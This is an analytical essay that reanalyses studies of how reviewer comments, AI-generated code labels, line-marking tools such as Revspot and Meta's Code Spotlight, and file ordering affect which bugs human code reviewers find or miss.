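The evidence that comments don't distract reviewers is weaker. In the first change, reviewers who saw the comment found the other type of bug 16 percentage points less often. If the true detection rate without a comment is 82%, the interval for the odds ratio is consistent with a rate between 30% and 90% with one. In the second change, if the rate without a comment is 64%, the corresponding range is 31% to 82%.

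Across both changes, 27 of 43 reviewers (63%) found the other type of bug with the comment, compared with 30 of 42 (71%) without it. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 29 percentage points to a gain of 11. The 11-point loss on unmarked errors in the dictation experiment is well within that range.

Spadini and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few participants, but argue that a larger experiment with the same proportions would find only a trivial effect. They measure the effect with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. For the other type of bug, their counts give a phi of −0.05 in the second change, which is tiny, but −0.18 in the first. A phi of −0.18 here means that about one in five of the reviewers who would have found the bug without the comment missed it with the comment. To have an 80% chance of detecting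 such a loss, an experiment would need nearly 120 reviewers in each group, about six times as many as reviewed the first change.

The team could also have missed some harm because, of the 243 people who opened the experiment, it excluded everyone who skipped or skimmed the code. Someone who saw the comment, assumed a colleague had already done the work and left would not have counted as missing a bug. But the final groups were almost equal in size, so there is no sign that the comment made many people leave.

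Reviewers found more of the unmarked bugs in total with the comment than without it, even if it did distract them from the other bug. In the first change, they found an average of 1.29 of the two unmarked bugs with the comment and 0.94 without it. In the second, the averages were 1.05 and 0.96. However, the researchers had planted a second bug of the type the comment described. When a comment is about an isolated fault, there is no second bug of that type to find, but the comment could still distract reviewers from other types.

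### From a colleague's comment to a machine's

Reviewers may react differently when they believe a machine wrote the comment. A colleague who leaves one remark has not necessarily read every line, so the lack of other remarks is weak evidence that the rest of the code is correct. An AI reviewer normally processes the whole change, so reviewers may be more reassured when it leaves code without comment. This experiment could not detect that kind of automation bias.

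Spadini's participants also saw only one comment, and it was correct. A longer list, like the one GPT-4 produced in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, could remind reviewers of more types of bug, but it takes more attention to read and check.

Spadini and colleagues have published their materials, so other researchers could repeat the experiment, telling some participants that the comment came from an AI tool and others that it came from a colleague. If the first group found fewer of the other bugs, the supposed source of the comment would be the cause.

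Some participants seem to have relied on one kind of automated check, the test code that came with each change. They said they had missed a bug because they assumed the tests covered the corner cases. Passing tests can reassure a reviewer much as an unmarked film can reassure a radiologist. But everyone saw the tests, so the experiment does not show whether people would have found more bugs without them.

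### Code labelled as AI-generated

A label showing that an AI wrote part of a file also makes that part stand out, although it does not indicate a fault in the code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* examines how such labels affect where reviewers look. The 32 participants worked at 20 organisations and averaged seven years' experience in the software industry. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file.

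People had written all the code before ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot came out. In two of each participant's four files, the researchers highlighted one or two segments and added a header that credited them to a fictional AI tool and gave a date and a supposed prompt. The study used seven such segments, from 2 to 25 lines long. Some participants saw a given segment with a label and others saw it without one, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the results. The order of the files also varied, so practice is unlikely to explain them.

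The researchers recorded how long participants looked at each segment and how far their eyes jumped between fixations. Longer jumps suggest skimming rather than close reading.

Participants looked longer at code when it had a label, especially complex code. Viewing time rose from about 15 seconds to 20 for a six-line segment with nested conditions, and by about 15 seconds, or 60%, for the 25-line segment. Labels barely changed viewing time for the shortest segments. They did not measurably change the length of participants' eye jumps either.

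The researchers conclude that people spent more time on labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. Jump length alone does not establish this, because someone who reads a function twice at the same pace has checked it more thoroughly than someone who reads it once, even if the jumps are equally long.

It is also unclear how much of the extra time came from suspicion of AI. Fourteen participants said they had used the prompt in their review. Some kept looking back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they matched. They might have done the same if code written by a human programmer had come with a similar description.

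### Did labelled code take time from the rest?

Extra time on labelled segments would be a sign of narrowed attention only if participants spent less time on the rest of the file. The eye tracker recorded that time, but the researchers do not report it and have not released the raw data, so outsiders cannot check.

Any shift of time from other code to labelled code was probably small in these short files. Even the extra 15 seconds on the longest segment is only 2.5% of a ten-minute session. One participant, a test manager, spent longer on the two files with labels than on the two without, which suggests that the extra time did not come from other code. A reviewer with a deadline and a pull request of 50 files may have to take that time from other code.

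The experiment provides no evidence on missed bugs. The researchers planted faults, such as wrong variables and function calls, in both labelled and unlabelled code. But they told participants that their performance would not be assessed, and they did not count how many participants found the faults.

Labels may also change which faults people look for. Twenty participants said they had used the same criteria for all code, while the other 12 said they had judged labelled code differently. Those who trusted AI more looked mainly for poor style and readability because they expected few logic errors, whereas those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. A reviewer could therefore spend extra time on a labelled function and still miss a bug in it because they were checking for something else. The comment in Spadini's experiment may also have drawn attention to a type of bug as well as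 to a place in the code.

According to *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, an earlier experiment by Bertram and colleagues (2020) did find that reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written a patch. Gaze data alone cannot show whether this is a sensible way to check unfamiliar code or whether it lets through bugs that the tests do not cover.

### How software chooses lines to mark

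Other tools mark lines where they predict a problem. Yang Hong and colleagues built one such tool, Revspot, and present it in *Where Should I Look at?* (2022) as a way to save reviewers time. They had found that programmers often waited 15 to 64 hours for a first response to a change, and that large changes tended to wait longer.

Revspot learns from past reviews to predict whether a reviewer will comment on each new line and whether the programmer will revise that line before the change is accepted. The team tested these predictions on the open-source projects OpenStack Nova, OpenStack Ironic and Qt Base.

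*Help developers localize which lines of code are the most risky* describes a defect prediction method that finds suspicious lines by starting with whole files. Only 1% to 3% of the lines in a file may be faulty. The software splits past files into tokens, such as names and keywords, and counts how often each occurs. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then learns which tokens tend to appear in faulty files.

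When the model predicts that a new file is faulty, a technique called LIME estimates how much each token contributed to that prediction by creating many variations of the file with some tokens removed and observing how the prediction changes. The tool can then direct developers to the lines with the most influential tokens. Revspot also makes predictions for both files and lines.

A method that counts tokens can detect code that resembles earlier faulty code, but it does not analyse what the program does. It may mark a line because of a variable name that often appeared in faulty files. It cannot mark a missing check, because there is no token to mark, and it may not detect a contradiction between two hunks that each look normal.

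### What Revspot marked and missed

The 2022 paper gives only Revspot's best-known measure, top-10 accuracy, in its summary. An earlier version, *Where Should I Look at?* (2021), also gives the share of problem lines that the tool identified (recall) and the share of other lines that it wrongly identified as problems:

| Measure | Lines that drew a comment | Lines that the programmer revised |
|---|---|---|
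| Top-10 accuracy | 81% | 93% |
| Recall (median) | 50% | 45% |
| False alarm rate | 42% | 40% |

Top-10 accuracy usually means the share of cases in which at least one of the ten highest-ranked lines was correct. This is easy to achieve when a file has many problem lines. In the 2022 paper, Revspot's accuracy was 56% higher than a simpler method's for comments and 15% higher for revisions, so the simpler method must have reached about 52% and 81%.

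Revspot's results on the other two measures are much weaker. A tool that marked lines at random would mark the same share of problem lines as of other lines. Revspot marked 50% of the lines that drew a comment and 42% of those that did not, which is only slightly better than chance.

Suppose a change adds 100 lines and four of them deserve a comment. At these rates, Revspot would mark two of the four, along with about 40 of the other 96. A marked line would have a 4.8% chance of deserving a comment, compared with 3.5% for an unmarked line. A reviewer who read only the marked lines would skip more than half of the added lines but miss two of the four that deserve a comment.

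The ranking makes Revspot more useful than this example suggests, because reviewers can start with the lines at the top. But according to the 2022 paper, the tool is meant to reduce how many lines reviewers read, so missing more unmarked faults is the tradeoff for saving time. In mammography, the marks were meant to add to a full search, and the narrower search was an unwanted side effect.

Revspot's results come from comparing its predictions with past reviews, not from reviewers who saw its marks. They therefore estimate machine coverage, but not how often people would find the unmarked problems with or without the tool.

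### Learning from what reviewers noticed

A tool that learns from past comments may learn to overlook what reviewers overlooked. If no one commented on a faulty line or revised it, the line counts as sound in the tool's training data. In Spadini's experiment, only 2 of 17 reviewers found the second null value without a comment. If a team's reviewers missed such bugs as often, the tool would have few examples of them to learn from, even if the team's code contained many.

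The machine and the reviewers would then tend to miss the same faults, so marks would give reviewers little help where they most need it. The published recall may not show this weakness, because it covers only the problems that reviewers or programmers noticed.

Training on revisions helps somewhat, since programmers may correct faults that no reviewer mentioned. Records of bugs found after a change was merged would be better training data. In Spadini's experiment, the most helpful comment was about a type of bug that reviewers rarely check for, so a tool might help more by marking a few such bugs than by predicting ordinary comments accurately.

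Few researchers have studied this kind of tool. *Automating Code Review* (2025), a literature review, lists only three works on predicting which parts of a change deserve particular attention, compared with 36 on choosing a reviewer. *Towards Automating Code Review at Scale* describes an early tool that recommends hunks rather than lines. Its designers expected that much of a large change would not need detailed review, but warned that missing a small mistake can have major consequences.

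### Meta's Code Spotlight

Newer tools use language models that can explain their marks. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes Code Spotlight, which Meta developed to help people review code written by AI agents. A language model proposes parts of a change that may need attention. A second pass checks each proposal on five points, including whether the claim is correct and whether a senior engineer would accept it. The reviewer sees the few most serious places that remain, each with a reason and advice on what to check.

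The team tested Spotlight on 298 changes, 208 of which contained at least one problem that a human reviewer had raised. The test left out minor complaints and problems that no one could recognise from the change itself. On those 208 changes, the results were:

| Measure | Spotlight | Meta's earlier AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Changes correctly flagged as needing a comment | 58.2% | 23.9% |
| Changes with a real problem located in the top five findings | 9.8% | 3.0% |
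| Share of known problems identified | 9.7% | 3.3% |
| Share of findings that matched a known problem | 10.8% | 3.6% |

Spotlight did better than the earlier tool on every measure, but it still missed about nine in ten of the known problems. Some of its other findings may have been real problems that the human reviewers overlooked, so the last row probably understates its accuracy. The reviewers' oversights are less likely to explain why Spotlight found so few of the known problems.

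This coverage is far below the 47.7% that Claude Opus 4.6 reached in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, even though Spotlight used a model from the same family, Claude Opus 4.5. But the tests differed. Spotlight was given only the change and its immediate context, and it had to match a wider range of human comments, not just confirmed bugs. A team therefore cannot infer a tool's coverage from the model it uses.

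At such low coverage, even slight narrowing would cancel the benefit. Suppose that Spotlight's marks raised detection of the marked problems by 50 percentage points. With 9.7% of problems marked, reviewers would find about 5 more of every 100 problems. If detection of the unmarked problems fell by just over 5 percentage points, that gain would disappear. An experiment the size of Spadini's could not reliably detect such a fall.

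### When the absence of marks replaces a reviewer

Meta also uses Spotlight to help decide whether a change needs a reviewer before it is merged. Another part of the system estimates drift, or how far the AI agent's code departs from what the programmer wanted. If drift is low and Spotlight marks nothing, the programmer can confirm that the change is correct and merge it without waiting for a colleague. A colleague may still review some of these changes later.

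Without marks, a change may then get no initial search by a reviewer, rather than just a less attentive one. The programmer still checks it, but any bug that only a colleague would have noticed gets through, at least until a later review.

If Spotlight does not flag a change, that is only weak evidence that the change is sound. It flagged 58.2% of the changes with known problems and missed the other 41.8%. The results for all 298 changes imply that it did not flag about 62% of those without a known problem. If one change in ten had a problem, about one in 14 of the changes that Spotlight did not flag would still have one. The drift score may identify some of these, but a low score shows only that the code does what the programmer asked for, and that request may be wrong.

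Maddila and colleagues report no defects from changes that programmers reviewed themselves. However, Meta introduced the system in spring 2026 and the team published its results in July, and bugs can stay hidden for much longer than that. Meta later reversed 0.33% of these changes, compared with 0.17% of ordinary ones. Maddila and colleagues call this rate slightly elevated and acceptable for an early version, but it is about twice the ordinary rate, even though the system is supposed to select safer changes for self-review. They do not give the number of self-reviewed changes, so 0.33% could mean a single reversal among about 300.

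## File order in code review

Software can steer reviewers without marking any lines, through the order in which it lists the changed files. GitHub, Gerrit and most other review tools list them alphabetically by path, which is the file's folders followed by its name. A tool could instead put the files it estimates are most likely to contain a bug at the top. But moving some files up pushes others down. If reviewers search the end of the list less carefully, they may miss bugs there that they would have found in an alphabetical list, much as a radiologist may miss an unmarked cancer.

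### How closely reviewers follow the list

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli argue in *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review* that alphabetical order leaves reviewers to work out for themselves how the parts of a change fit together. Many reviewers still follow it. Bacchelli (2022) reports from that research that reviewers started with the first file in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40% of their moves between files were to the next file in the list.

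*Not One to Rule Them All* (Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) examined the order in which reviewers commented on files in 23,241 pull requests from 100 Java and Python projects. In 44.6% of the pull requests, the reviewer went back up the alphabetical file list at least once to leave a comment. About a fifth of these reviewers commented on the files with the most changed lines first, but hardly any did so when commenting on many files. In large reviews, the comments followed alphabetical order more closely, with small deviations. Bouraffa and colleagues suggest that reviewers fall back on this default order when a change is large.

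Comments are an imperfect record of reading order, because a reviewer may read every file in order and only then go back to write. Reviewers who departed from alphabetical order commented on 42.1% of the files, compared with 39.0% for those who kept to it. Bouraffa and colleagues take this as a reason to encourage other orders, but the difference could arise even if order had no effect on how thoroughly people search, because a review with comments on eight files has many more chances to count as out of order than one with comments on two.

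### Fewer comments further down

*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), the main study of file position, combined records of past reviews with an experiment. The records covered 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub, 26,685 of which had at least one comment from a person. In changes with two to ten files, the first files received the most comments and the last files the fewest.

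These files also differed in ways other than position. For example, test files tend to come late in the alphabet and get fewer comments, while files with many new lines get more. Fregnan and colleagues therefore fitted a model that adjusts for the lines added and deleted, whether the file is a test, and the number of people commenting. Its coefficients imply that the odds of receiving any comment were about 24% lower for the last of five files than for the first. When the team counted only comments on the first version of each change, the odds were about 16% lower.

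Reviewers who see the same problem in several files may mention it only once, which would also concentrate comments near the top. The team checked 100 pull requests for such comments and found them in eight, too few to explain much of the pattern. However, alphabetical order sorts files by folder, so early and late files may differ in ways that the model does not capture. And a file without comments may have had nothing wrong with it.

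### The same bug in first and last place

The experiment avoids these problems by moving the same bugs between two positions. Fregnan and colleagues wrote a Java change with five files of 44 to 63 lines each and planted one bug in each of two files. The first bug was a corner case. The documentation promised a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. The second was a missing "break", the instruction that stops a program from continuing into the next case in a list of options. Without it, the program charged British customers twice for shipping.

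The tool randomly assigned each participant to one of two versions. In one, the file with the corner case came first and the file with the missing "break" came last. In the other, these two files were swapped. The team renamed the files so that they appeared in alphabetical order in both versions. Participants did not know about the planted bugs and reviewed the change as they would at work.

| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last | p-value |
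|---|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 0.011 |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 0.346 |

Fregnan and colleagues summarise the first row as 64% lower odds of finding the bug when its file came last. The counts in the table give:

odds in first place = 34 / 22 ≈ 1.55

odds in last place = 18 / 32 ≈ 0.56

odds ratio = 0.56 / 1.55 ≈ 0.36

An odds ratio of 0.36 means that the odds fell by 64%. The probability of finding the bug fell from 61% to 36%, a drop of 25 percentage points, or about two-fifths. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) confuse odds with probability in *Does Order Matter?* when they write that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be detected. The correct figure is 69% for the corner case and 21% for the missing "break".

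The experiment was too small to measure either effect precisely. A rough 95% interval for the fall in detection runs from 6 to 43 percentage points for the corner case. For the missing "break", it runs from a fall of 28 points to a rise of 10, so position could have mattered as much for this bug as for the corner case.

Fregnan and colleagues suggest that position mattered less for the missing "break" because it is easier to recognise. A reviewer can spot it as a broken pattern, whereas finding the corner case means reading the documentation and comparing it with the code. One participant who missed the corner case admitted not reading the documentation carefully enough. The explanation is plausible, but the results don't establish that position affected the two bugs differently. The 16-point gap between the two losses could easily be due to chance (p of about 0.25).

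Taking both bugs together gives clearer evidence. Each of the 106 participants had one bug in the first file and one in the last. Of the 50 who found exactly one, 34 found the bug in the first file and 16 found the bug in the last (p of about 0.02). File position therefore seems to affect detection in general, at least for changes like this one.

### Time on screen and what participants believed

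The first file was on participants' screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1 minutes. This is consistent with people giving the last file less attention, but Fregnan and colleagues did not track eye movements, and a file can be on screen while the reviewer thinks about something else. Participants may also have spent some of the extra time on the first file working out what the change was about.

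The team offers two explanations for why reviewers might miss more errors in later files. People tend to pay less attention to items that come late in a sequence, and reviewers may have used up their working memory on the earlier files. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also does not show whether participants failed to read the faulty line or read it and saw nothing wrong.

After the review, participants saw both bugs and said whether position had influenced their result. For the corner case, 73% said it had not, and 76% said the same for the missing "break". Many may have been right, since position did not affect anyone who would have found the bug in either place. But each person saw only one order, so they could not know how they would have done with the other.

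The five files had few links between them, and none between the two with bugs. This made it easier to isolate the effect of position, but in ordinary changes reviewers often have to return to an earlier file to understand a later one, and they might then read the earlier file more carefully. On the other hand, reviewers have far more reason to tire before the end of a change with 40 files.

### What the other files lose

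Researchers can test reviewers without marks but not without a file order, because some file always has to come last. A fair test of a ranking tool therefore compares it with the alphabetical list it replaces.

Suppose that detection falls in equal steps across five files, from 61% in the first to 36% in the fifth. (The experiment measured only the two ends.) If a tool moves the fifth file to the top, the chance of finding a bug in that file rises by 25 points. The other four files each slip one place, and the chance of finding a bug in any of them falls by about 6 points. If the change contains one bug and the tool chooses a file at random, the gain and the losses cancel out:

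(1/5 × 25) − (4/5 × 6.25) = 0

The ranking raises average detection if the file it moves to the top holds the bug more than one time in five. If the tool picks the right file half the time, detection rises by about 9 percentage points on average. When it picks the wrong file, reviewers are about 6 points less likely to find the bug than before. Re-sorting the whole list can reduce detection more for a single file, since reviewers are 25 points less likely to find a bug in a file that drops from first place to last.

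This calculation assumes that people react only to a file's position. Reviewers who know that software has sorted the files by risk have another reason to skim the end of the list, since a low rank suggests that a file is safe. Their losses on low-ranked files could be much larger than 6 points. The experiment could not detect this kind of automation bias because participants saw what looked like an ordinary alphabetical list.

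When two people review the same change, a team could give them the files in opposite orders. Suppose each reviewer finds 61% of bugs in the first file they read and 36% in the last, and they work independently. If both use the same order, together they find 85% of the bugs in the first file and 59% in the last. With opposite orders, they find 75% in each of those files, which is slightly more on average. This is only a calculation based on one bug, but a team could easily try it.

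### Bug fixes after 330,343 pull requests

Rahman, Codabux and Roy looked for the same effect on real bugs. They collected 330,343 merged pull requests, each with at least two files, from 182 open-source projects in five programming languages. For each file, they found the next pull request that changed it. They counted the file as having a bug that the earlier review missed if that next pull request had a commit (a saved set of changes) that altered the file and whose message included a word such as "bug", "fix" or "crash".

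This gave them 756,814 cases in which someone changed a file again, and 57.5% met the definition. The share rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for those in thirtieth. The association between position and later bug fixes is statistically significant because there are so many files, but it is very weak. The correlation is 0.022, so position accounts for about 0.05% of the variation.

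Even this weak association may have little to do with reviewers' attention. Every pull request has a first file, but only a very large one has a thirtieth. The first row of the comparison therefore mixes changes of all sizes, while the last comes only from the largest. And the share of files with later bug fixes varied much more with the size of the change than with position:

| Files in the pull request | Share of files with a later bug fix |
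|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | over 60% |
| 10 | 35.1% |
| 20 or more | over 59% |

Suppose that position has no effect, and that 60% of files in both small and very large changes have later bug fixes, compared with 35% of files in medium-sized changes. If seven in eight first-place files come from small or very large changes, the bug-fix rate for first-place files is about 57%. The thirtieth files all come from very large changes, so their rate is 60%. Most of the observed rise would then appear even if no reviewer paid less attention to the end of a list.

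Comparing early and late files within changes of the same size would remove this problem. One of Rahman and colleagues' statistical models includes size, but it predicts comments instead of later bug fixes and leaves out file position.

Alphabetical order also reflects what a file is for. Rahman and colleagues point out that files listed early may more often contain core code that other parts depend on, and such code tends to have more bugs regardless of its position. That would make the harm from a late position look smaller than it is. They did not adjust for each file's complexity or how often programmers changed it, so the true effect of position could be larger or smaller than the figures suggest.

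The measure of missed bugs is also imprecise, because a later fix may address a bug that predates the earlier pull request or a new requirement that no reviewer could have foreseen. Rahman and colleagues therefore rightly describe their result as an association, not as proof that alphabetical order causes bugs. The result is consistent with the experiment but adds little to it.

### Comments in larger changes

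In their data, reviewers also comment on a smaller share of files in larger changes. Each additional file lowers the odds that any given file receives a comment by about 8.7%. Ten additional files would lower the odds by 60%, reducing a 50% chance of a comment to 29%. Perhaps reviewers pay less attention to each file in a large change, or perhaps a larger share of the files need no discussion, such as those where a programmer has only updated a name.

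Files that later needed a bug fix were slightly more likely to have received a comment in review, with odds about 17% higher after adjusting for the size of the change. Comments may still be useful, since difficult code probably attracts both comments and bugs, and many comments are about style or clarity. But the result is a reason for caution about studies that use comments to measure whether reviewers found the bugs, as most of the work on better file orders does.

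### What developers think of alphabetical order

Rahman and colleagues summarise an earlier survey of 1,355 developers from 67 countries about file order. Only 10.2% considered alphabetical order the best way to go through a change with several files, and 57.6% said that it made them switch between unrelated code more often and added to their fatigue. About two-thirds wanted tools to group files that depend on each other and to let reviewers change the order.

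In the survey, 63.9% of respondents were also concerned or unsure about whether the default order might cause them to miss bugs, whereas about three-quarters of participants in the experiment denied that position had affected them. These results may seem to conflict because the questions differed. It is easier to accept that a list might mislead reviewers in general than that it has just misled you. The survey figure also combines worried respondents with unsure ones, and developers who dislike the default may have been more likely to respond.

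The survey is better evidence of how reviewers work than of how many bugs they miss. In it, 42.4% of respondents said they followed the alphabetical order, and the rest said they used another strategy. Any effect of a file's position is likely to be weaker for reviewers who choose their own order.

### Related files together

The best-developed proposal for a different order groups related parts of a change instead of ranking files by risk. In *BBS Ordering Principles*, Baum lists the rules he developed with Schneider and Bacchelli. Under these rules, tools should place related parts as close together as possible, ideally on the same screen, and give reviewers information before they need it. If these two aims conflict, grouping takes priority. Reviewers should also be able to understand the rules behind the order, and the tool should make the groups visible.

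Keeping related files together could help reviewers find bugs that involve the relation between two files, which they may overlook if ten unrelated files separate the two. According to Bouraffa and colleagues, the principles for ordering files are based on interviews with professional developers, logs of 292 review sessions, a survey of 201 reviewers and earlier research on how people understand programs. None of that involved counting bugs in the files that came last.

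Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli later tested whether the order in which the parts of a change are shown affects the efficiency of a review. In their experiment, published in 2019, reviewers were significantly more effective on small changes, but the results on order were inconclusive. Efficiency describes the review as a whole, so even a clear result would not show whether reviewers missed more bugs in the parts shown last. Grouping related files doesn't remove the order problem either, since one group must still come last.

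### Tests first

Only one of these experiments on deliberate ordering clearly counted the faults in the part that reviewers saw last. *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) compared reviews that began with the tests to reviews that began with the production code, the code that users run. Supporters of starting with the tests argue that the tests show what the new code is supposed to do.

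The analysis covered 92 people, most of them professional developers, who reviewed one or two changes to a small open-source Java project. The researchers had planted bugs and maintainability problems, such as misleading names or documentation, in both the tests and the production code. The tool randomly assigned each review to show the tests first, the production code first, or only the production code.

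| Planted fault | Found with tests first | Found with production code first | Found with production code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in tests | 40% | 17% | not shown |
| Maintainability problems in tests | 18% | 13% | not shown |
| Bugs in production code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability problems in production code | 8% | 21% | 18% |

Only the first and last rows show a statistically significant difference between the two orders. Reviewers who started with the tests found more than twice as many of the bugs in the tests, but fewer than half as many of the maintainability problems in the production code. Both groups took about the same time, so those who started with the tests seem to have moved effort from the production code to the tests.

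Reviewers who saw only production code found 18% of the maintainability problems, compared with 8% for those who started with the tests. This is close to the comparison needed to detect narrowing, because the faults were the same and reviewers were assigned to groups at random. But both groups found 28% of the bugs in the production code, which usually matter more than maintainability problems.

The loss may depend heavily on the code. Spadini and colleagues used only two code changes, and their model implies that the odds of finding a maintainability problem in production code were about 94% lower in one change than in the other. The measured loss therefore comes mainly from a few problems in a single change.

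The tool put one part above the other and also hid the second part until the reviewer clicked a button. On GitHub, reviewers can see the later files just by scrolling down, so the loss there may be smaller. It might also be larger, because this experiment's changes were short and reviews took only about seven minutes.

Many developers would be reluctant to start with the tests. In a separate survey of 103 people, 5% always started with them and 13% almost always did. One respondent wrote that "the longer you are reviewing, the more sloppy you get" and preferred any carelessness to fall on the tests. Two developers interviewed by the team favored keeping to the tool's order because jumping between files might make them skip one.

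### Largest changes first

Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, tried a simpler rule that lists the files with the most added and deleted lines first. They collected 51,566 reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a programming tool made by JetBrains, and analysed the 9,475 that had several files and at least one comment on them. On average, a change had about 15 files, and reviewers commented on fewer than two.

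The team labeled files problematic if reviewers had already commented on them, then calculated where those files would have appeared in each list. Nobody reviewed any code in the new order. One measure was the average of 1 divided by the position of the first commented file, which would be 1 if that file always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. It was 0.538 for alphabetical order and 0.560 for largest first. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, and both orders placed about the same share of commented files in the top ten.

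The test may underestimate the benefit, as Bagirov and colleagues note, because the original reviewers saw an alphabetical list and so probably commented more on files near the top of it. But counting positions overstates the benefit of putting the largest files first, because a file with 400 changed lines offers more to comment on than one with four, and a reviewer has to read all 400 before reaching the second file. Moving a commented file from third place to first saves little reading if that file is also the longest.

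The study could not count defects in the files placed last. If reviewers had overlooked a bug in a small file, that file had no comment and counted as unproblematic, so the new order would push it further down without lowering the scores.

Bagirov and colleagues separately examined 235 reviews in which someone commented on a file only in a later round, although the file had been there from the start. These are the closest examples in the data of faults that reviewers first missed and then noticed. Listing the largest files first did not place these files significantly higher than alphabetical order did. Ordering by size might therefore help reviewers find sooner what they would notice anyway, but do little to help them find what they tend to miss.

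### Predicted hot spots first

*An Empirical Study on Code Review Activity Prediction and Its Impact* (Olewicki, Habchi and Adams, 2024) is the closest test of a ranking tool. The team's software predicts which files are hot spots, meaning files that a reviewer will comment on or the programmer will revise. It uses the text of the added and deleted lines and information such as the files' size and history. *An empirical study on code review activity prediction in practice* (2024), a summary of the same work, reports that the team evaluated the predictions on three open-source and two industrial datasets.

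Unlike Bagirov and colleagues, Bouraffa and colleagues also had people review code in the new order. They report that 29 expert reviewers wrote 23% more comments when the predicted hot spots came first than when the files were in alphabetical order. The reviewers' precision (the share of the files they picked out that were hot spots) rose by 13%, and their recall (the share of hot spots they picked out) rose by 8%.

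The rise in recall is encouraging, because a large loss at the end of the list would have pulled it down. But these figures combine hot spots near the top with any that the software wrongly placed near the bottom, so they give no separate count of faults in the files placed last. Suppose that recall rose from 50% to 54%, an increase of 8%. If the software had put four in five hot spots near the top, reviewers could have found 60% of those and only 30% of the rest:

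(0.8 × 60%) + (0.2 × 30%) = 54%

The total would be the same if they had found 54% of both. The first case would be a serious loss on the files that the software misjudged, while the second would be no loss.

As with the line-marking tools, file-ordering software trained on what reviewers and programmers noticed may put files with overlooked bugs near the bottom, where reviewers seem least likely to find them.

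To measure directly how many bugs reviewers miss because software ranks the files, experimenters could plant bugs in files that it ranks low. One group of reviewers would see the files in alphabetical order, a second would see the ranked list without knowing how it was sorted, and a third would see the ranked list and know that the most suspect files came first. Comparing the first two groups would show how many of the planted bugs reviewers miss because of the files' position. Comparing the last two would show how many more they miss because they trust the ranking.
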